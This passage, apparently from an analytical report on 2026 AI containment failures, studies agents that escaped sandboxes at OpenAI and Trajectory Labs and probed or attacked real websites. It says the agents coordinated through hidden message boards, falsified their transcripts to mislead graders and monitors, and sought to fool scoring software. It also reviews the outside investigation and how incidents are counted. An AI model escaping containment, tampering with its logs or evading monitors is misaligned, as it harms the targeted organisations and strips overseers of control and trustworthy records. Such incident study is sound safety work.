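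The latest case with a detailed public account happened in October at the research company Trajectory Labs, rather than at a large developer. The company was studying how agents behave when a task is impossible. It asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, supposedly from a benchmark run by Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for passwords and private records, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which relays a report by BleepingComputer.

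Epoch AI noticed the activity and gave the agents a way to send messages to its staff. Within three hours it recorded 487 messages and 36,411 requests to a test page it had set up. The researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the website, but some agents recognised the copy and got back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this independently. As with Hugging Face, the target detected the intrusion, even though the experiment was meant to show what such agents would do.

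### Which explanation fits which decision

The incidents involved several separate decisions, and the three explanations apply to them differently:

| Decision | Experts judged wrongly | Nobody asked an expert | People didn't act on warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's approval of its sandbox before July | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Letting the run continue on 27 June | Yes | No | Yes |
| Restarting the evaluations on 7 July | Probably | In part | Yes |
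| Starting the tests that Irregular oversaw | No evidence | Possibly, about the final setup | No evidence |
| OpenAI's training environment in September | Probably | No evidence | In part |
| Moving Trajectory Labs' agents to a local copy | Probably | No evidence | Possibly |

The decision of 27 June is the clearest error of judgement. The staff on call were the right people to ask, and they had correctly worked out what the agents were doing. They may have dealt with dozens of harmless alerts that month, so it is easy to judge them unfairly in hindsight. But this alert had already shown that agents meant to be isolated were communicating, so the containment had failed even if nobody had been harmed. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they accepted eroded seals because the erosion had not yet caused the loss of a Shuttle.

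Poor communication may explain more about the restart on 7 July than poor judgement does. The leaders involved lacked facts that their colleagues had known for weeks. Even excellent experts would probably have made the same mistake if nobody had told them about the message board. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It has since introduced clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop or restart a run.

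Someone may also have warned OpenAI before any of these decisions. The Stack relays a Financial Times report that the company was told, after earlier tests in which models escaped their environments, that its training approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". The report is second-hand, and The Stack doesn't identify who gave or received the warning, so it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own account of the alerts.

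California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it had lost control of them at least 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested the allegations. Ignoring signs is also a different failure from missing them, because it means that someone noticed the signs and disregarded them.

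Outside experts soon said what OpenAI should have done. Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack in July that agents did not need direct access to the software service, and that OpenAI appeared not to have monitored the environment at all. OpenAI later removed the service from that environment, which supports his first point. His second point was too strong, because OpenAI's tools had raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, though these did not lead OpenAI to keep the evaluations stopped.

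The documents suggest that the isolation was never in place in the tests that Irregular oversaw, so experts may never have judged the actual setup. The September breach looks more like a misjudgement, since OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its research environments. The breaches are therefore weak evidence about how well experts judge a barrier they have inspected, but better evidence that organisations may not inspect the barrier they are using, or may fail to pass on what their staff have seen.

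### Six days to investigate

OpenAI let three outsiders study what its agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. It planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They received no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

The extra days changed their findings considerably. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, chosen because the agents had used the message board. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding "shifted greatly". Cotra wrote that on the second-to-last day they discovered the agents' efforts to manipulate their own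 records. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan, the independent report would probably have left out those efforts.

About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but they could not rule out more extensive falsification, which would have been harder to spot. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. The two statements may refer to different logs. Still, anyone who judges containment from an agent's records now has to consider whether the agent could have changed them.

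The investigators also depended on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind roughly 5% of the agents in the incident. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. They had no access to the internal model behind the other 95%, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

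The scope was narrow too. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the activity in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour, but not to assess whether the safeguards had been effective. The only independent inquiry into the incident therefore didn't examine whether OpenAI's judgement of the sandbox had been reasonable. Most of what the public knows about that judgement, and about the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, comes from OpenAI.

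Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting respected researchers, but object that a company with so much at stake chose the investigators and decided what they could see. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and to release details for others to study. METR had itself argued in July that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data.

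OpenAI says it investigated extensively, had outside advisers check its key findings and published the results. It also notified the organisations affected. Wijk and colleagues praise its staff for being forthcoming, and say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also disclose that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their openness about this pressure is a reason to trust them, but every investigation that depends on a company's permission will be subject to it.

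In November OpenAI agreed to give four organisations, including METR, deeper access to its models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Inc. Russia reports that one of the four, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can still withhold some material.

### What surprised an expert

Cotra's expectations show how hard it can be to judge such an incident even after it has happened. She had come third of 421 people in the forecasting survey described earlier, and was working on this kind of risk. She knew before the investigation that OpenAI's models had escaped and attacked Hugging Face, but afterwards she listed five things she had been very wrong about.

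She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately and occasionally come across each other's notes, but hundreds had worked together through several message boards. She had also thought that they attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, and mostly wanted to learn how to fool the software that scored them. She was also surprised that agents would risk failing their own tasks to help the group, and that they put so much effort into changing their records.

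OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on agents searching for solutions, so the two teams still differ somewhat on the motive. This matters for containment because an agent that is only searching for an answer might stop once it finds one, whereas these agents continued for days. Cotra now expects that by early 2027 AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Her five surprises are a reason to doubt that even a forecaster with her record can make such forecasts precisely.

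### Incident counts without a denominator

A June 2026 version of METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from before the July attack, lists 44 incidents in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that reported them anonymously. Twenty-five involved both deception and going beyond the task. None involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all. Within weeks, agents falsified transcripts in July, which made that conclusion less reassuring.

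The list cannot be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 instances of cheating. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's documentation and three from OpenAI's. A company that publishes more will have more incidents on the list, so these counts don't show whose agents misbehave more often. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

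Other counts are far higher because they measure something else. California alleges at least 80 incidents at OpenAI alone. Hindustan Times reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in total. Even a single event is difficult to count. The Hugging Face attack could be counted as one failure of a shared service, three mistaken decisions by staff or 700 cases of an agent breaking the rules.

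Scoring the experts who approved these environments also requires knowing how many approved environments held. Suppose that ten failed in a year. If experts had approved 1,000 environments and given each a 1% chance of failing that year, they were well calibrated. If they had approved 100,000 at 1% each, they should have expected 1,000 failures, so they were far too pessimistic. If they had approved 1,000 and given each a 1 in 10,000 chance, they underestimated the risk by a factor of 100.

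Developers rarely publish their successes in a form others can count. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, healthcare and industry collect reports of near-misses as well as accidents. The failed attempt of 8 May would have been a useful near-miss to report, but OpenAI published it only after the disaster that followed. The Vanguard USA mentions another possible near-miss from October, when the AI company Cohere said Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to send a file from a sandboxed test to a server in Beijing.

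The other missing number is the probability of failure that experts gave beforehand. None of the developers or evaluators involved in these breaches appears to have published one for its sandbox, although people in AI do give probabilities for much larger questions. Lahav puts the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade "very close to zero", while Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Without probabilities for the sandboxes and the number of environments that held, nobody can calculate a calibration score for the judgements of 2026. Developers might still be able to count those environments from old logs, but they can't recover probabilities that nobody wrote down, because a reviewer who now knows about a breach cannot reliably say what she would have answered before it.
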